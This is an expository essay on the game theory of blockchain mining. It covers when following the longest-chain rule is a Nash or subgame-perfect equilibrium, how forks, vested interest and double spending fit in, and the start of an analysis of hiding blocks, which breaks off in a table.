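Electricity costs don't affect which parent a miner should build on if the machines use the same amount on each, but they do affect whether to mine at all. If a block is worth r and mining costs a miner k per stage, skipping a stage saves k and gives up αr on average, so the miner should run the machines only if αr is at least k. When that condition holds, following the rule with the machines always on remains the best strategy. If some parent were cheaper to build on than the end of the chain, a miner might fork just to save money.

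Paying miners for blocks also gives them a reason to participate. Karakostas and colleagues consider a different scheme, which splits a fixed reward in proportion to stake as long as somebody makes at least one block. When participation is free, following the protocol is again an approximate equilibrium, because nobody can raise their reward much by deviating. When participation costs money, a small participant does better by switching the machine off and collecting the reward anyway. Karakostas and colleagues cite Algorand, a proof-of-stake system that, when they wrote, paid people for the coins they owned whether or not they helped run the network.

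The proof also keeps each miner's share of mining power, αᵢ, constant. Jofré and colleagues find that a powerful enough miner can make the others' revenue negative and push them out of mining. If rivals leave before the game ends, the attacker's α rises, and the extra blocks it finds afterwards might make up for those it lost in the attack. The fixed-power model leaves out this motive for forking, which matters more over months than over a hundred blocks.

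### Any single chain will do

The proof uses the longest-chain rule only to show that all the blocks form one chain when everyone follows it. Any other strategy profile that produces a single chain also gives each miner αᵢT, so it is a Nash equilibrium too. Conservative mining is one example, because when everyone follows it, there is never a younger branch to ignore. Its exact definition hardly matters, as long as miners following it extend the chain when there is only one.

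The miners don't need to agree on how to respond to a fork. One could plan to follow the longest branch, another to stay with the oldest, and a third to build on whichever branch has more of their own blocks. If someone forked, the three might work against each other for the rest of the game. But nobody forks, so these plans don't reduce anyone's reward, and the profile is still an equilibrium.

In a Nash equilibrium, miners can also all plan to abandon the main chain and join any fork as soon as it appears. No plan is more favorable to a deviator, but forking still isn't profitable because the deviator would already have been paid for every block they found. The Nash condition therefore puts no limit on what miners in the finite mining game plan to do after a fork, whereas in the chain-store game the store must plan to fight at least half the time to keep the local business out.

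Protocol designers can use this freedom. The protocol in *Inertial Mining* has miners move to each new last block, as Bitcoin's does, and differs only once there is a fork. Ewerhart's other result, that neither the longest-chain rule nor conservative mining is subgame perfect, also concerns forks, in which miners already have blocks on competing branches.

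## Why the rule fails after a fork, and what backward induction puts in its place

*Finite blockchain games* shows that the longest-chain rule and conservative mining are not subgame perfect, because in some forks a miner earns more by deviating from them. The examples and proofs below are derived from the same reconstructed game and are not Ewerhart's own. In that game, blocks are public, miners earn one unit for each of their blocks on the final chain, and a tie goes to the branch that reached its length first.

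### Two rival blocks and one stage left

Suppose three miners, I, J and K, each have a third of the mining power and play a game of three stages. J finds the first block, A. Miner I finds the second, B, but puts it beside A instead of on top of it. Both branches are now one block long, A came first, and one stage remains.

Under the longest-chain rule, all three miners extend A. If miner I follows the rule, B is orphaned whoever finds the last block, and miner I earns one block with probability 1/3. If miner I extends B instead and finds the last block, B's branch becomes two blocks long and both of miner I's blocks count, so the expected payoff is 2/3. If J or K finds the last block, miner I gets nothing either way. Following the rule halves miner I's expected payoff, so the rule is not a Nash equilibrium of this subgame.

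Miner I should not have created B, because extending A at stage 2 was worth 4/3 blocks, one for certain plus a third of another. Now that B exists, the miner can only choose what to do next.

In the chain-store game, the punisher's plan is not credible. Here, J's plan to keep extending A is credible because J has a block there, but it is not credible that the forker will follow the instruction to give up their own block.

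The example also works before the last stage. Suppose two branches tie at any point in the game, miner I has m blocks on the later branch and none on the earlier one, and everyone else follows the rule. Miner I can try once to extend the later branch and return to the rule if somebody else finds the next block. If the attempt succeeds, that branch takes the lead and the others switch to it. The new block counts as it would have on the earlier branch, and miner I's m old blocks count again. Miner I loses nothing by trying and gains αm on average.

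If miner I also has n blocks on the earlier branch, the gain is α(m − n). So in a tie, each miner wants to build on the branch that holds more of their own blocks, as miners do in Arenas and colleagues' model.

### One block behind

A miner whose branch has fallen behind must win more than once to save it, and may lose new blocks in the attempt. Suppose two stages are left. J and K have built a branch of four blocks, two each, and miner I has a rival branch of three.

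Under the rule, miner I writes off the three blocks and joins the longer branch for two stages, which is worth 2/3. The alternative is to extend the shorter branch and return if the next block goes elsewhere:

- With probability 2/3, J or K finds the next block. Miner I gives up and has one more chance on the longer branch, worth 1/3.
- With probability 1/3, miner I finds it and the branches tie at four. J and K stay on theirs. Miner I finds the last block with probability 1/3 and then earns five blocks, or else earns nothing.

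Miner I's expected total is 2/3 · 1/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 · 5 = 7/9, which is more than the 2/3 expected from obeying. J and K each expect 2/9 of a block less than if miner I had obeyed. Miner I gains only 1/9 because fighting on also shortens the final chain.

With m blocks of their own on a branch that is one block behind and two stages left, a miner gets 2α by obeying and

α · α(m + 2) + (1 − α) · α

by fighting on. The second is larger exactly when

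α(m + 1) > 1

A miner with a third of the mining power is indifferent with two blocks and profits from the plan with three. If more than two stages remain, the plan is still profitable under the same condition, because a miner who returns to the longer branch loses nothing in the later stages.

A simple account explains both examples. As long as everyone else follows the rule, a miner who fights for a branch gains or loses, compared with giving up at once,

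m · P(win) − (expected number of blocks found during the fight and then lost)

In the first example this is 1 · 1/3 − 0 = 1/3. In the second it is 3 · 1/9 − 2/9 = 1/9. A miner with no blocks on the branch has m = 0 and cannot gain, so nobody profits from starting a fork. The Nash equilibrium holds because every miner starts the game with m = 0, but the rule fails in subgames where a miner already has blocks to save.

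For a branch two blocks behind with three stages left, the same account gives the condition α²(m + 2) > 1 + α. The table shows how many blocks of their own a miner needs before continuing on a branch is better than abandoning it, when just enough stages remain to overtake the other branch.

| Mining power | Tied | One block behind | Two blocks behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 109 |
| One third | 1 | 3 | 11 |
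| 50% | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Small miners will almost never hold ten blocks on a losing branch, so for them the rule fails mainly in ties.

Conservative mining fails more completely. Suppose that miner J finds block A, miner I mines a competing block B at the same height, miner K extends B, and one stage is left. Conservative miners keep extending A because its branch is older. If one of them finds the last block, A's branch reaches length two, but B's branch got there first and wins the tie, so the new block earns nothing. It would earn 1 if it extended B's branch instead. All three miners therefore do better by extending B's branch, even J, who found A.

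### Letting chance move first

Backward induction shows what miners would do instead. It is easiest to apply when one player moves at a time, but in the mining game all miners choose parent blocks simultaneously at every stage.

It doesn't matter that miners choose simultaneously. A miner's choice of parent changes the tree only if that miner finds the block, so each miner can choose as if certain to find it. The analysis is the same if chance draws the finder first and only that miner then picks a parent. A strategy still names one parent for each possible tree, and any given set of strategies produces each final tree with the same probability in both versions.

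Having chance move first also removes a technical difficulty by eliminating hidden choices. Strictly speaking, a subgame requires the players to know which point in the game they have reached. In the original version they never do, because nobody sees which parent blocks the unlucky miners were working on.

The result is a finite game of perfect information with chance moves, and backward induction solves every such game. A tree's value to a miner is an average over who finds the next block, and each finder picks the parent that leads to the tree worth most to them. If several parents are equally good, the finder can pick any of them. This gives a definite choice at every point, so the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which no miner randomises.

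In a game of any length, the player who finds the last block adds it to the longest branch. If several branches tie for longest, they choose the one with the most of their own blocks. Adding the block to a shorter branch could at best make it as long as the longest one, and it would then lose the tie-break.

The closest published calculation is in *Blockchain Mining Games*, which describes a fork by two numbers: a for the length of the miner's own branch and b for the length of everyone else's. At each pair the miner either keeps mining or capitulates, whichever has the higher value, and the value of mining on is an average over who finds the next block. If the miner never gives up and the game never ends, the probability of winning follows Nakamoto's catch-up formula, with one extra block to find because the miner has to take the lead:

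(α / (1 − α))^(1 + b − a)

for α below one half. With a third of the power, that is 1/2 from a tie and 1/4 from one block behind, compared with 1/9 in the second example, where only two stages remained. But the paper pays miners by share, and it assumes that all the others follow the longest-chain rule. It therefore finds the best reply to the rule, whereas in a subgame-perfect equilibrium every miner must be choosing well after every fork.

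### The three-stage game in full

With three equal miners and T = 3, the full solution is short. We again assume that J found the first block, A; the other cases differ only in names.

After two finds, the tree has one of three forms. If the two blocks form a chain, whoever finds the third extends it and earns 1 for it, since a third block anywhere else would be an orphan. If J found both blocks and put them side by side, every miner is indifferent between the two. The interesting form is the fork between J's block A and miner I's block B:

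| Finder of the last block | Earns by extending A | Earns by extending B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 1 | A |
| I | 1 | 2 | B |
| K | 1 | 1 | either |

K expects 1/3 from this position whether it picks A or B, so it is indifferent between them. If K picks A, miner I expects 2/3 and J expects 1. If K picks B, those two amounts are swapped.

The next step back is stage 2, where only A exists. If miner I or K finds the second block, extending A gives the finder that block plus a third of the next, or 4/3, while a rival block is worth at most 1. If J finds it, extending A is worth 7/3, while placing the block beside A is worth 4/3. Everyone therefore extends A at stage 2, and at stage 1 the first block is the only possible parent. The game ends with a single chain of three blocks, and each miner's expected reward is one block.

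Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game produces that chain, and so does the longest-chain rule. The strategies conflict after a fork, which miner I abandons under the rule. A miner who forks at stage 2 expects only 1/3 if they then follow the rule, but between 2/3 and 1 if they then act in their own interest. The rule therefore overstates the loss from forking, but the actual loss is still large enough to stop anyone from doing it.

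### A single chain for any distribution of power

The same outcome can be reached in a game of any length, however unequal the miners are. The argument works backward from the end of the game and uses the bound from the Nash proof, that no miner can earn more than the number of blocks they find.

The claim is that, whenever the tree is a single chain, the rest of the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every miner who finds a block extends that chain. With no stages left, there is nothing to prove. Suppose the claim holds whenever r stages remain, and consider a single chain with r + 1 stages remaining. Chance draws a miner with mining power α who already has n blocks on the chain.

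If the miner extends the chain, there is still only one chain, and by assumption all later finders will extend it too. The miner then has n + 1 blocks and expects αr more, for a total of n + 1 + αr. If the miner builds anywhere else, the chain forks, but the bound still limits the miner's expected total to n + 1 + αr. Extending the chain is therefore a best choice.

At every position that contains a fork, players use the strategies given by backward induction. Together these strategies are subgame perfect, and on the equilibrium path they produce one chain. The proof puts no limit on mining power. The result matches the Nash result, except that the plans for what to do after a fork are credible instead of arbitrary.

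Not every subgame-perfect equilibrium has a single chain, although the proof shows that at least one does. Suppose that miner I has 80% of the power, J and K have 10% each, and T = 5. J finds the first block, A, and miner I finds the second, B, and places it beside A. Three stages remain. If J finds the next block and adds it to A, miner I would keep building on B and would probably win, so J expects at most 0.92 blocks. Adding it to B gives J an expected 1.2 blocks. If K finds the next block instead, K expects 1.2 blocks from adding it to B and 0.56 from adding it to A. Everyone therefore builds on B, and A is certain to become an orphan.

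Miner I expects 3.4 blocks whether it forks or extends A, so either choice can be part of an equilibrium. This game therefore has one subgame-perfect equilibrium with a single chain and another in which miner I forks and wipes out J's block. J loses a whole block to the fork, and miner I gains nothing from it. In the three-stage game, forking at stage 2 would lower the forker's expected reward, because the owner of the threatened block still has a good chance of saving it.

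The proof also depends on miners caring only about how many of their blocks count. Ebrahimi, Guennewig and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Consensus on Blockchains*, study users who care about what the ledger records, and find that the longest-chain rule fails to produce agreement when the users differ enough from one another. A user in such a game may gain by omitting or altering past data, and a bound on the number of blocks does not prevent this.

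### Forks that nobody chose

One could object that this doesn't matter in practice. If miners extend a single chain in equilibrium, they never reach the positions where following the longest-chain rule is a mistake, so the rule's flaw doesn't affect their rewards.

Within the model, the objection is mostly right. The rule and the subgame-perfect strategies can produce identical records and payoffs. The off-path instructions still matter because a player considering a deviation has to predict how the others would respond. For example, *Double-Spend Counterattacks* describes a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody attacks because the victim could counterattack in the same way.

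Outside the model, forks happen by accident, because news of a new block takes time to travel. *Blockchain Mining Games* put the rate in 2016 at one every 60 blocks. More recently, Anthony Towns used a much lower figure of about one visible fork per thousand blocks, or one a week, in a discussion that b10c (2026) started after an unusually long fork (*Two block reorg at height 941880*). He suspected that the real number was higher, since his own node saw one of the competing branches only after it had won.

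Accidental forks affect small mining pools more than large ones. When a pool finds a block, its own machines can start on the next one at once, so a large pool faces less competition while the block is still reaching other miners. *Recovering pre-2015 Bitcoin stale blocks from merged-mined chains* (2026) cites a theoretical estimate by Antoine Poinsot that a pool with 1% of the mining power loses blocks at about twice the rate of a pool with 30%. This pattern is harder to confirm in real pools because systematic monitoring of forks began only in 2015.

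The delay also changes what the first-seen rule requires of a miner. In the model, everyone sees A before B. On a real network, the miner who found B sees B first, so the rule requires that miner to stay on B. This removes the conflict in the first example, because staying on B is also in the miner's interest as long as the branches are tied. The rule and the miner's interest can conflict only once the other branch pulls ahead.

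Suppose that a miner has m blocks on a branch that is at least one block behind, and that everyone else follows the rule. If the miner finds the next block, putting it on the longer branch earns 1. Putting it on the shorter branch leaves the miner with m + 1 blocks there, and the branch is at best tied. From a tie, the formula in *Blockchain Mining Games* limits the chance of winning to α/(1 − α), however much time remains. Fighting on is therefore worth at most (m + 1)α/(1 − α), which is no more than 1 when

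α ≤ 1/(m + 2)

After an ordinary accidental fork, m is 1, and a miner with up to a third of the power has no reason to break the rule. A miner with more than half should break it if at least two stages remain. Between a third and a half, the best choice depends on how many stages are left. With 45% of the power and six stages to go, a miner can gain about 0.016 of a block by breaking the rule, which is probably too little to justify writing new software.

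The fork that b10c reported, on 23 March 2026, was a longer race. Two mining pools, AntPool and ViaBTC, found one block each on one branch while a third pool, Foundry, found two on the other. Foundry then found a third block and won, orphaning the AntPool and ViaBTC blocks. The approximate timestamps in the block headers put Foundry's second block six seconds after ViaBTC's. If they are right, Foundry was briefly one block behind and still working on its own branch. Some participants suspected a deliberate attack, but the records do not show whether it was one. Another monitor had logged an announcement of Foundry's first block three seconds after AntPool's, and a delay between the pool and its machines could explain the six seconds.

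It is also hard to tell from the chain what AntPool and ViaBTC did after losing the lead, because Foundry found seven blocks in a row and a miner's choice of parent is recorded only if that miner finds a block. Each pool had one block to save, so by the condition above neither had a reason to keep mining on the trailing branch unless it had more than a third of the mining power. Towns guessed from past cases that two-block forks of this kind occur about once every three years.

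Following the longest-chain rule is also an equilibrium in a model where forks are routine. In *Mean Field Analysis of Blockchain Systems*, Georghiades, Tanaka and Vishwanath (2026) let each miner receive each new block after a random delay and choose a parent from the blocks received so far. They represent the other miners by their average behaviour and work out one representative miner's best reply. Under mild assumptions, following the rule also maximises the fraction of blocks that end up on the longest chain.

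The method of Georghiades and colleagues requires many equally powerful miners, each with a negligible effect on the chain. Such miners hardly ever have a block at stake in a fork, and a tiny α satisfies the condition α ≤ 1/(m + 2) for any plausible m. Georghiades and colleagues acknowledge that some cryptocurrencies have pools with a significant share of the power. For example, Biais and colleagues report that ten pools had about 95% of Bitcoin's computing power in January 2018.

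Large pools are most likely to resist the rule in a long fork, where they have had time to accumulate blocks. A pool with 10% of the mining power should keep mining a branch that is one block behind if it has ten blocks there. Only a software fault or a split in the network is likely to produce a fork that long. In March 2013, a software fault caused one, and BTC Guild gave up its blocks on the longer branch to end the split, which a miner who counts only blocks would not have done. One possible reason, which the block-count payoff leaves out, is that coins may be worth more on a chain that everybody accepts. Biais and colleagues assume that a branch's coins gain value when more miners work on it, so a miner may prefer to have fewer coins on the accepted chain.

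## Random and open-ended horizons

It makes sense for a pool to give up its own blocks to end a split only if coins are worth more on an accepted chain than on a disputed one. Biais and colleagues base their model on that idea, and they also replace the known last stage with a random horizon. The differences from the finite game come mostly from the new payoff and less from the random horizon.

### Leaving at a random time

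There are M miners, each of which could also be a pool. Miner m finds blocks at rate θₘ and leaves the game at a constant rate λₘ, so a miner who has stayed for a year is no more likely to leave the next day than one who has stayed for a day. A departing miner sells all the coins earned so far to a newcomer, who takes over the machines and has the same preferences and beliefs. The game therefore never ends, although every miner eventually leaves.

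A miner who is still playing always expects to find θₘ/λₘ more blocks. For example, a miner with 20% of the mining power and an average stay of 100 blocks always expects to find 20 more. Biais and colleagues note that this kind of exit affects long-term payoffs exactly as a discount rate of λₘ would. Events in the distant future therefore count for little, so the one-shot deviation principle holds, unlike in games where players care about long-run shares.

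A block earns its owner G(K), where K is the number of miners working on its branch at the moment the owner leaves. The function G has three properties:

- G(0) = G(1) = 0, because a coin that only one miner recognises is worthless.
- G never falls as K rises.
- G(K₁) + G(K₂) ≤ G(K₁ + K₂), so splitting the miners between two branches never creates value.

A block from before a fork belongs to both branches and earns G(K) + G(M − K). No block can earn more than G(M), so a miner with n blocks expects to earn at most (n + θₘ/λₘ) · G(M). This is the finite game's upper bound with each block valued at G(M).

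The payoff does not depend on the length of a branch or on mining power, because G depends only on the number of miners. A miner with 60% of the power who works alone on a branch earns nothing there, but would probably win in the finite game.

### One chain as a Markov perfect equilibrium

Biais and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that there is a Markov perfect equilibrium with a single chain, in which all miners follow the longest-chain rule on the equilibrium path and earn the most they could. In their proof, miners build on the end of the original chain, which takes the older branch at every fork. This strategy is conservative mining, which fails in the finite game as soon as a younger branch is ahead.

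Whatever the tree looks like, miner m never gains by building somewhere else until the next event while everyone else stays on the original chain. If m leaves next, the blocks on the original chain earn at most G(M) each and any others earn at most G(1), which is zero. If another miner finds the next block, m's choice has no effect. If m finds it, the block earns G(M) on the original chain and nothing anywhere else, because nobody will build on it.

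In the finite game, miner I should respond to the earlier fork between J's block A and its own block B by mining on B, because one more block would make that branch the longest. Here J and K would stay on A even if B's branch grew longer, so miner I has no reason to extend B.

The longest-chain rule, taken literally, still fails in a tie, for the same reason as in the finite game. This does not affect the proposition, which requires the rule only on the equilibrium path, where there is only one chain.

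### Forks that happen because everyone expects them

The same reasoning supports equilibria in which miners abandon blocks. Suppose that at each event all miners see a random number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to mining, which economists call a sunspot. In Proposition 2, miners extend a single chain until the number first exceeds 1 − ε, then all go back f blocks, start a new branch there and stay on it. This is a Markov perfect equilibrium for any ε, however small, and any whole number f, provided the chain is long enough.

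No miner gains by staying on the old branch, because a branch with one miner on it is worth G(1) = 0. Even a miner who found all f of the abandoned blocks would get nothing for them by staying, whereas the next block is worth G(M) on the new branch.

The owners of the abandoned blocks lose and no one gains, so all miners would do at least as well in the first equilibrium. But each miner responds to what they expect the others to do, and the model does not determine which expectation they will share. Biais and colleagues mention one practical limit on f. When they wrote, Bitcoin's main software contained a list of checkpoints, old blocks that no valid fork could replace, so miners would have had to change the software to start a fork before the latest checkpoint.

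### The split of March 2013

A random number stands for whatever makes people expect a change, which in March 2013 was an online discussion among miners and developers. It was under way about an hour and a half after Bitcoin's 0.7 and 0.8 branches separated at around 22:00 UTC on 11 March. The developer Gavin Andresen said that the 0.8 branch was longer and that the first rule of Bitcoin was "majority hashpower wins". Another developer, Luke Dashjr, objected that keeping 0.8 would mean adopting rules the older software rejected. BTC Guild said it could put 0.7 back in the majority by itself, and asked for confirmation that it should.

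At 1:30 a message on the Bitcointalk forum asked miners to stop working on the 0.8 branch. The 0.7 branch caught up at about 6:20, about eight hours after the split, and by 7:30 miners had abandoned the 0.8 branch, leaving more than 24 orphaned blocks. Biais and colleagues compare BTC Guild to the miners in Proposition 2, who give up their own rewards because they expect everyone else to switch branches.

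The price of a bitcoin on the Bitstamp exchange fell 25%, from about $48 at 1:00 to about $36 at 3:00. Biais and colleagues use this to support their assumption that forks reduce the value of coins. The drop fits that assumption, but traders at 3:00 also didn't know which branch would survive or which payments would stand, and either worry could have lowered the price regardless of how many miners were on each branch.

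If the split caused the price to fall, a pool had a reason to surrender. Suppose that a pool holds H coins from before the split and L coins on the branch it may abandon, and that ending the split would bring the price back from $36 to $48. Its coins are worth 48H if it surrenders and 36(H + L) if it holds out, so surrendering is better when H is more than three times L. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whose account Biais and colleagues quote, offers an explanation that does not depend on a price effect. If BTC Guild thought that the 0.7 branch would win anyway, each further block it found on 0.8 would only have added to its losses, so it would lose least by moving first. The chat log is consistent with both explanations, and also with the pool just wanting to help.

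### Lasting splits and vested interest

All miners switch to the new branch together in Proposition 2, whereas the fork in Proposition 3 is permanent because some miners have too many rewards on the old branch to leave it.

Let vₘ be the number of miner m's blocks among the last f, which is m's vested interest in the old branch. Suppose everyone expects K of the M miners to start a new branch f blocks back and the other M − K to stay. To simplify the algebra, the proposition assumes that G(K) + G(M − K) = G(M). Biais and colleagues then require, for each miner who stays,

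(θₘ/λₘ) · [G(K) − G(M − K)] < vₘ · [G(M − K) − G(M − K − 1)]

and for each miner who moves,

(θₘ/λₘ) · [G(K) − G(M − K)] > vₘ · [G(M − K + 1) − G(M − K)]

The left-hand side is the number of blocks the miner still expects to find times the extra value of each one on the more popular branch. The right-hand side is the number of blocks the miner already has on the old branch times one miner's effect on their price. The miner joins the majority if the left-hand side is larger and stays on the old branch if it is smaller.

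Biais and colleagues give an example with five identical miners, where G(2) = 6/5, G(3) = 9/5 and G(4) = G(5) = 3. If three move and two stay, a new block is worth 3/5 more on the new branch. A miner who stays would, by leaving, cut the price on the old branch from 6/5 to zero. Staying is therefore best for a miner whose vested interest is more than half of θ/λ, and moving is best for one whose vested interest is less than θ/λ. Suppose that each miner expects to find four more blocks, and that the last eight blocks are divided as follows:

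| Old blocks held | Extra value of future blocks on the new branch | Value at stake on old blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | stay |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.6 | stay |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | move |
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | move |
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | move |

The miners can split even when their holdings are equal. If each of the five expects to find 20 more blocks and holds 12 of the last 60, each has enough to stay if one other miner stays, but little enough to move if two others move. Any two of the five could therefore end up as the minority. Vested interest limits which miners might stay, and which of them do depends on what they expect the others to do.

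In this example, the two miners who stay must together hold more than θ/λ abandoned blocks, so the fork's depth f must also exceed θ/λ. With an average stay of 100 blocks and five equal miners, f must be at least 22, or about 55 if the miners hold equal numbers of the abandoned blocks.

The new branch must attract more than half of the miners, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to move. There must be at least four miners, and they must be large enough to affect the price. If one miner's departure left G unchanged, the right-hand sides would be zero and everyone would join the majority. Once the split begins, it strengthens itself because each side keeps adding blocks to its own branch.

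The proof relies on rather artificial behavior off the equilibrium path. If later deviations upset the two conditions, all miners ignore the blocks found since the split. This deters some deviations, but real miners seem unlikely to agree on it. The proof also requires the fork to be unlikely at any given moment (ε must be small). Otherwise, miners might put blocks in odd places beforehand to change who holds what and so prevent the fork.

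The best-known lasting split is Ethereum's. In 2016 a thief took money from TheDAO, an investment fund that ran as code on Ethereum, and most participants adopted new software that cancelled the theft. A minority refused to rewrite the record and continued the old branch, now called Ethereum Classic. In May 2018 it had about 3.5% of Ethereum's computing power, and its coin was worth about 3% as much as Ethereum's.

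Vested interest explains this case less well than conviction does. Biais and colleagues deal with it separately, by giving some miners a private benefit b for each block they make with the old software, as a fraction of the block's value. Those miners stay behind if

b ≥ G(K)/G(M − K) − 1

which in the five-miner example means a benefit of at least 50%.

The two percentages for Ethereum Classic also suggest that miners on a minority branch lose less than the model implies. If a branch has 3.5% of the computing power and a coin worth 3% as much, a machine earns roughly the same on either branch, because the difficulty falls when miners leave. Biais and colleagues hold the difficulty constant in these propositions, which matches Bitcoin for up to two weeks. They point out that easier mining would draw miners to the smaller branch, but do not work out the resulting equilibrium.

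### Blocks that arrive late

Proposition 4 adds a small chance, each time a miner finds a block, that one other miner doesn't hear of it until somebody finds the next one. This can happen only once in the game. The proposition also assumes that G(M − 1) = G(M), so one delayed miner does not lower the price.

There is then an equilibrium in which miners build on the longest chain they know of and, in a tie, stay where they were. The strategy in the proof includes the exception needed in the finite game, that a miner who has accidentally created a rival block keeps building on it while the branches are tied. If that miner finds the next block, both of the miner's blocks count, whereas only the new one would count on the other branch. The other miners switch if the rival branch takes the lead.

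Proposition 5 keeps the same delay but reverses the tie rule, so all miners move to the newer branch as soon as there is a tie, and the older block becomes an orphan. This is also an equilibrium, since nobody wants to be alone on the old branch. But miners have no reason to build on a rival's latest block rather than replace it, because they earn G(M) for the new block either way. Any small extra gain from replacing it, such as a high fee that can be collected again, would break the equilibrium.

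Most real forks are short enough for either version. Biais and colleagues collected the 935 forks that one Bitcoin node recorded between March 2014 and December 2017, and 928 of them were one block long. Longer ones had other causes. In July 2015, pools with about 40% of the computing power were building on blocks without fully checking them. They accepted some blocks that new rules made invalid, which led to one fork of six blocks and another of three.

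### Double spending

In Proposition 6, one miner gets a single chance to take back a payment S from the latest block. To do so, the miner must start a rival branch from that block's parent and find two blocks in a row before anyone else finds one. Biais and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which the miner tries this, and everyone else follows the longest chain, if

S > G(M) · (2 − γ)/γ

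where γ is the miner's chance of finding the next block. For 15 equal miners γ is 1/15, and the formula gives 29 block rewards, which they round to S > 30 G(M). At the 2018 reward of 12.5 bitcoins, that is 375 bitcoins. At the 3.125 bitcoins that a block has paid since 2024, it is about 94. They consider such an attack unlikely in practice, but add that the condition would be easier to meet if only the largest miner attacked. With 30% of the power, it is less than six rewards.

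A payment of less than thirty rewards can tempt a miner to double-spend. The formula gives a higher figure because it covers every miner in every position, including one that can only arise off the equilibrium path. In that position, the miner already has a block next to the one with the payment and could extend it, so the miner loses two blocks if the double spend fails. Normally a rival found the block with the payment, and the miner loses only one. The miner then compares γS with (1 − γ)G(M), which is the condition from the finite game, and with 15 equal miners a payment of 14 rewards is enough. The model also assumes that the seller ships after a single block and never forks back.

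### What a known last stage would change

The model of Biais and colleagues differs from the finite game in both horizon and payoff, and it helps to change them one at a time.

If the G(K) payoff stays the same but everyone settles on one known date, the value of a miner's coins on that date depends on how many miners are on their branch. If all the others are on one branch, the miner's best choice is to be there too, whichever branch it is. The last decision therefore has several equilibria, and the reasoning behind Propositions 1 and 2 still applies. Backward induction starts from this last decision, which depends on beliefs about the other miners, and it cannot remove that dependence at earlier stages.

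Lasting splits would be harder to sustain if miners knew the settlement date. Under random exit, a miner never knows which moment will set the price, so it has to support the old, smaller branch all the time. With a known date, only the final moment matters. A miner could collect the more valuable blocks on the popular branch and return to the old branch just in time to prop up its price. Until then, vested interest would no longer keep anyone on the old branch.

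Suppose miners again earn one unit for each block on the longest chain, and the game stops after each stage with probability q. Following the rule is still a Nash equilibrium, as it is with any end date that miners cannot influence. If there is a latest possible stage, backward induction works as before and gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a single chain.

The longest-chain rule still fails in a tie, even if the game is about to stop. For a miner with m blocks on a branch that is one block behind, the uncertainty does make a difference, because the game may stop after the miner has drawn level but before they can take the lead. Fighting on now pays if

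(1 − q) · α · (m + 1) > 1

and when q is zero this is the condition for a game with at least two stages left. A miner with a third of the power and three blocks to save should fight if q is below a quarter, and should otherwise give up.

The payoff therefore matters more than the horizon. In the finite game, the miner who finds the last block adds it to the longest branch without guessing what others think, and every earlier choice follows from that one by backward induction. When the price depends on how many miners support a branch, miners have to guess what others think at every stage.

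### A last stage that players cannot foresee

Azouvi and colleagues model their proof-of-stake protocol, Fantômette, as a game that ends at a stage T unknown to the players, although they say that a consensus game has an infinite horizon in theory. Payoffs at T depend on the part of the record that more than half of the players share. Players earn rewards for winning blocks and pay penalties for losing ones, with a larger penalty for ignoring one of their own earlier blocks.

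An open-ended horizon has no given probabilities for the end time T, so players cannot average over possible endings. This does not matter if one strategy is best for every T. The longest-chain rule is such a strategy in the mining game with block counts, so it remains a Nash equilibrium whatever miners believe about T.

The argument in Fantômette is less exact. Azouvi and colleagues reason that following the protocol at each turn makes a player's block more likely to win, and that publishing the block immediately lets later blocks refer to it. A player who knew their block was the last would expect no later blocks to refer to it, and so would have less reason to publish quickly. Hiding T avoids that problem.

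The result is an approximate equilibrium that also covers deviations by groups. A coalition of a third of the players raises the expected length of its runs of consecutive blocks from 0.39 to 0.42 by deviating, a gain of about 8%. If a quarter of the players behave as destructively as they can, the others' payoff per hundred blocks falls from 67 to about 61. Simulations with 150 players support these estimates. Like Nash equilibrium, this concept applies only from the start of the game, so it does not establish that players would carry out their plans after somebody deviates.

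### Many small miners and a slow network

Georghiades and colleagues also study an open-ended game, but with rolling settlement. In their mean-field model, many equally powerful miners each respond to the average behaviour of the rest. Their main setup has 1,000 miners, and a block takes on average a tenth of the time between blocks to reach a given miner, which would be a minute in Bitcoin.

Once about 99% of the miners are set to build on one block or its descendants, the miners who found the earlier blocks on the path to it receive their rewards. The finder of the block itself is paid only when the agreement moves on to a later one. If the tree reaches its maximum size, usually five blocks, without that much agreement, the game starts over and nobody earns anything for the blocks in it. Miners choose a parent block as though the blocks they have received were the only ones. Mining software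 behaves this way, but a fully rational miner would allow for blocks still on their way.

Under these assumptions, the longest-chain rule is an equilibrium. If everyone follows it, the fraction of blocks that reach the chain is close to 1/(1 + d), where d is the network delay measured in block intervals. When d is 0.1, about 91% of blocks reach the chain.

The longest-chain rule is not the only equilibrium. For trees of up to four blocks, Georghiades and colleagues checked all 1,152 strategies and found that 150 are equilibria. In most of these, nobody earns anything. If the others build at random, no block gains enough support to trigger a payment, so it doesn't matter what any one miner does. The paper's finding that the longest-chain rule puts the largest fraction of blocks on the chain rests on this check. Checking every strategy is not feasible for larger trees, since trees of five blocks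 already allow about 166 million.

Their search method starts with one strategy for everyone, finds the best reply, has everyone adopt it, and repeats until nothing changes. It reaches the longest-chain rule only when it starts from a similar strategy, so they call the rule "quite fragile". Proposition 2 relies on the same dependence on expectations, but in the search it appears without any public signal.

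Lasting splits cannot occur among miners this small, because none of them can affect the price of their old coins, and a branch with half of the miners never pays out. Georghiades and colleagues also assume that a miner who finds a block immediately announces it to everyone. A miner with a large share of the mining power may do better by keeping the block secret.

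## Hidden blocks and the mining-power thresholds

In the finite game, hiding a block earns nothing extra for miners whose payoff is the number of blocks they earn. A miner whose payoff is its share of the blocks can gain by hiding them with little more than a third of the mining power, and sometimes with much less. The *Technical Perspective* in Communications of the ACM describes the discovery that hiding blocks can be profitable as a challenge to Nakamoto's implicit assumption that all miners have the same view of the blockchain.

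### One hidden block

Suppose a pool with mining power α finds the first block in a three-stage game where ties go to the branch the other miners saw first. Under the longest-chain rule, the pool publishes the block and everyone builds on it. The pool could instead hide the block, build on it in private, and publish its branch when the others find a block or the game ends, while everyone else follows the rule.

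If the others find the second block, the pool publishes its hidden one and the two branches tie, so the pool needs to find the third block to win. If the pool finds the second block, it is two blocks ahead with one stage left and cannot lose.

| Finds in stages 2 and 3 | Probability | Blocks, rule | Blocks, hiding | Share, rule | Share, hiding |
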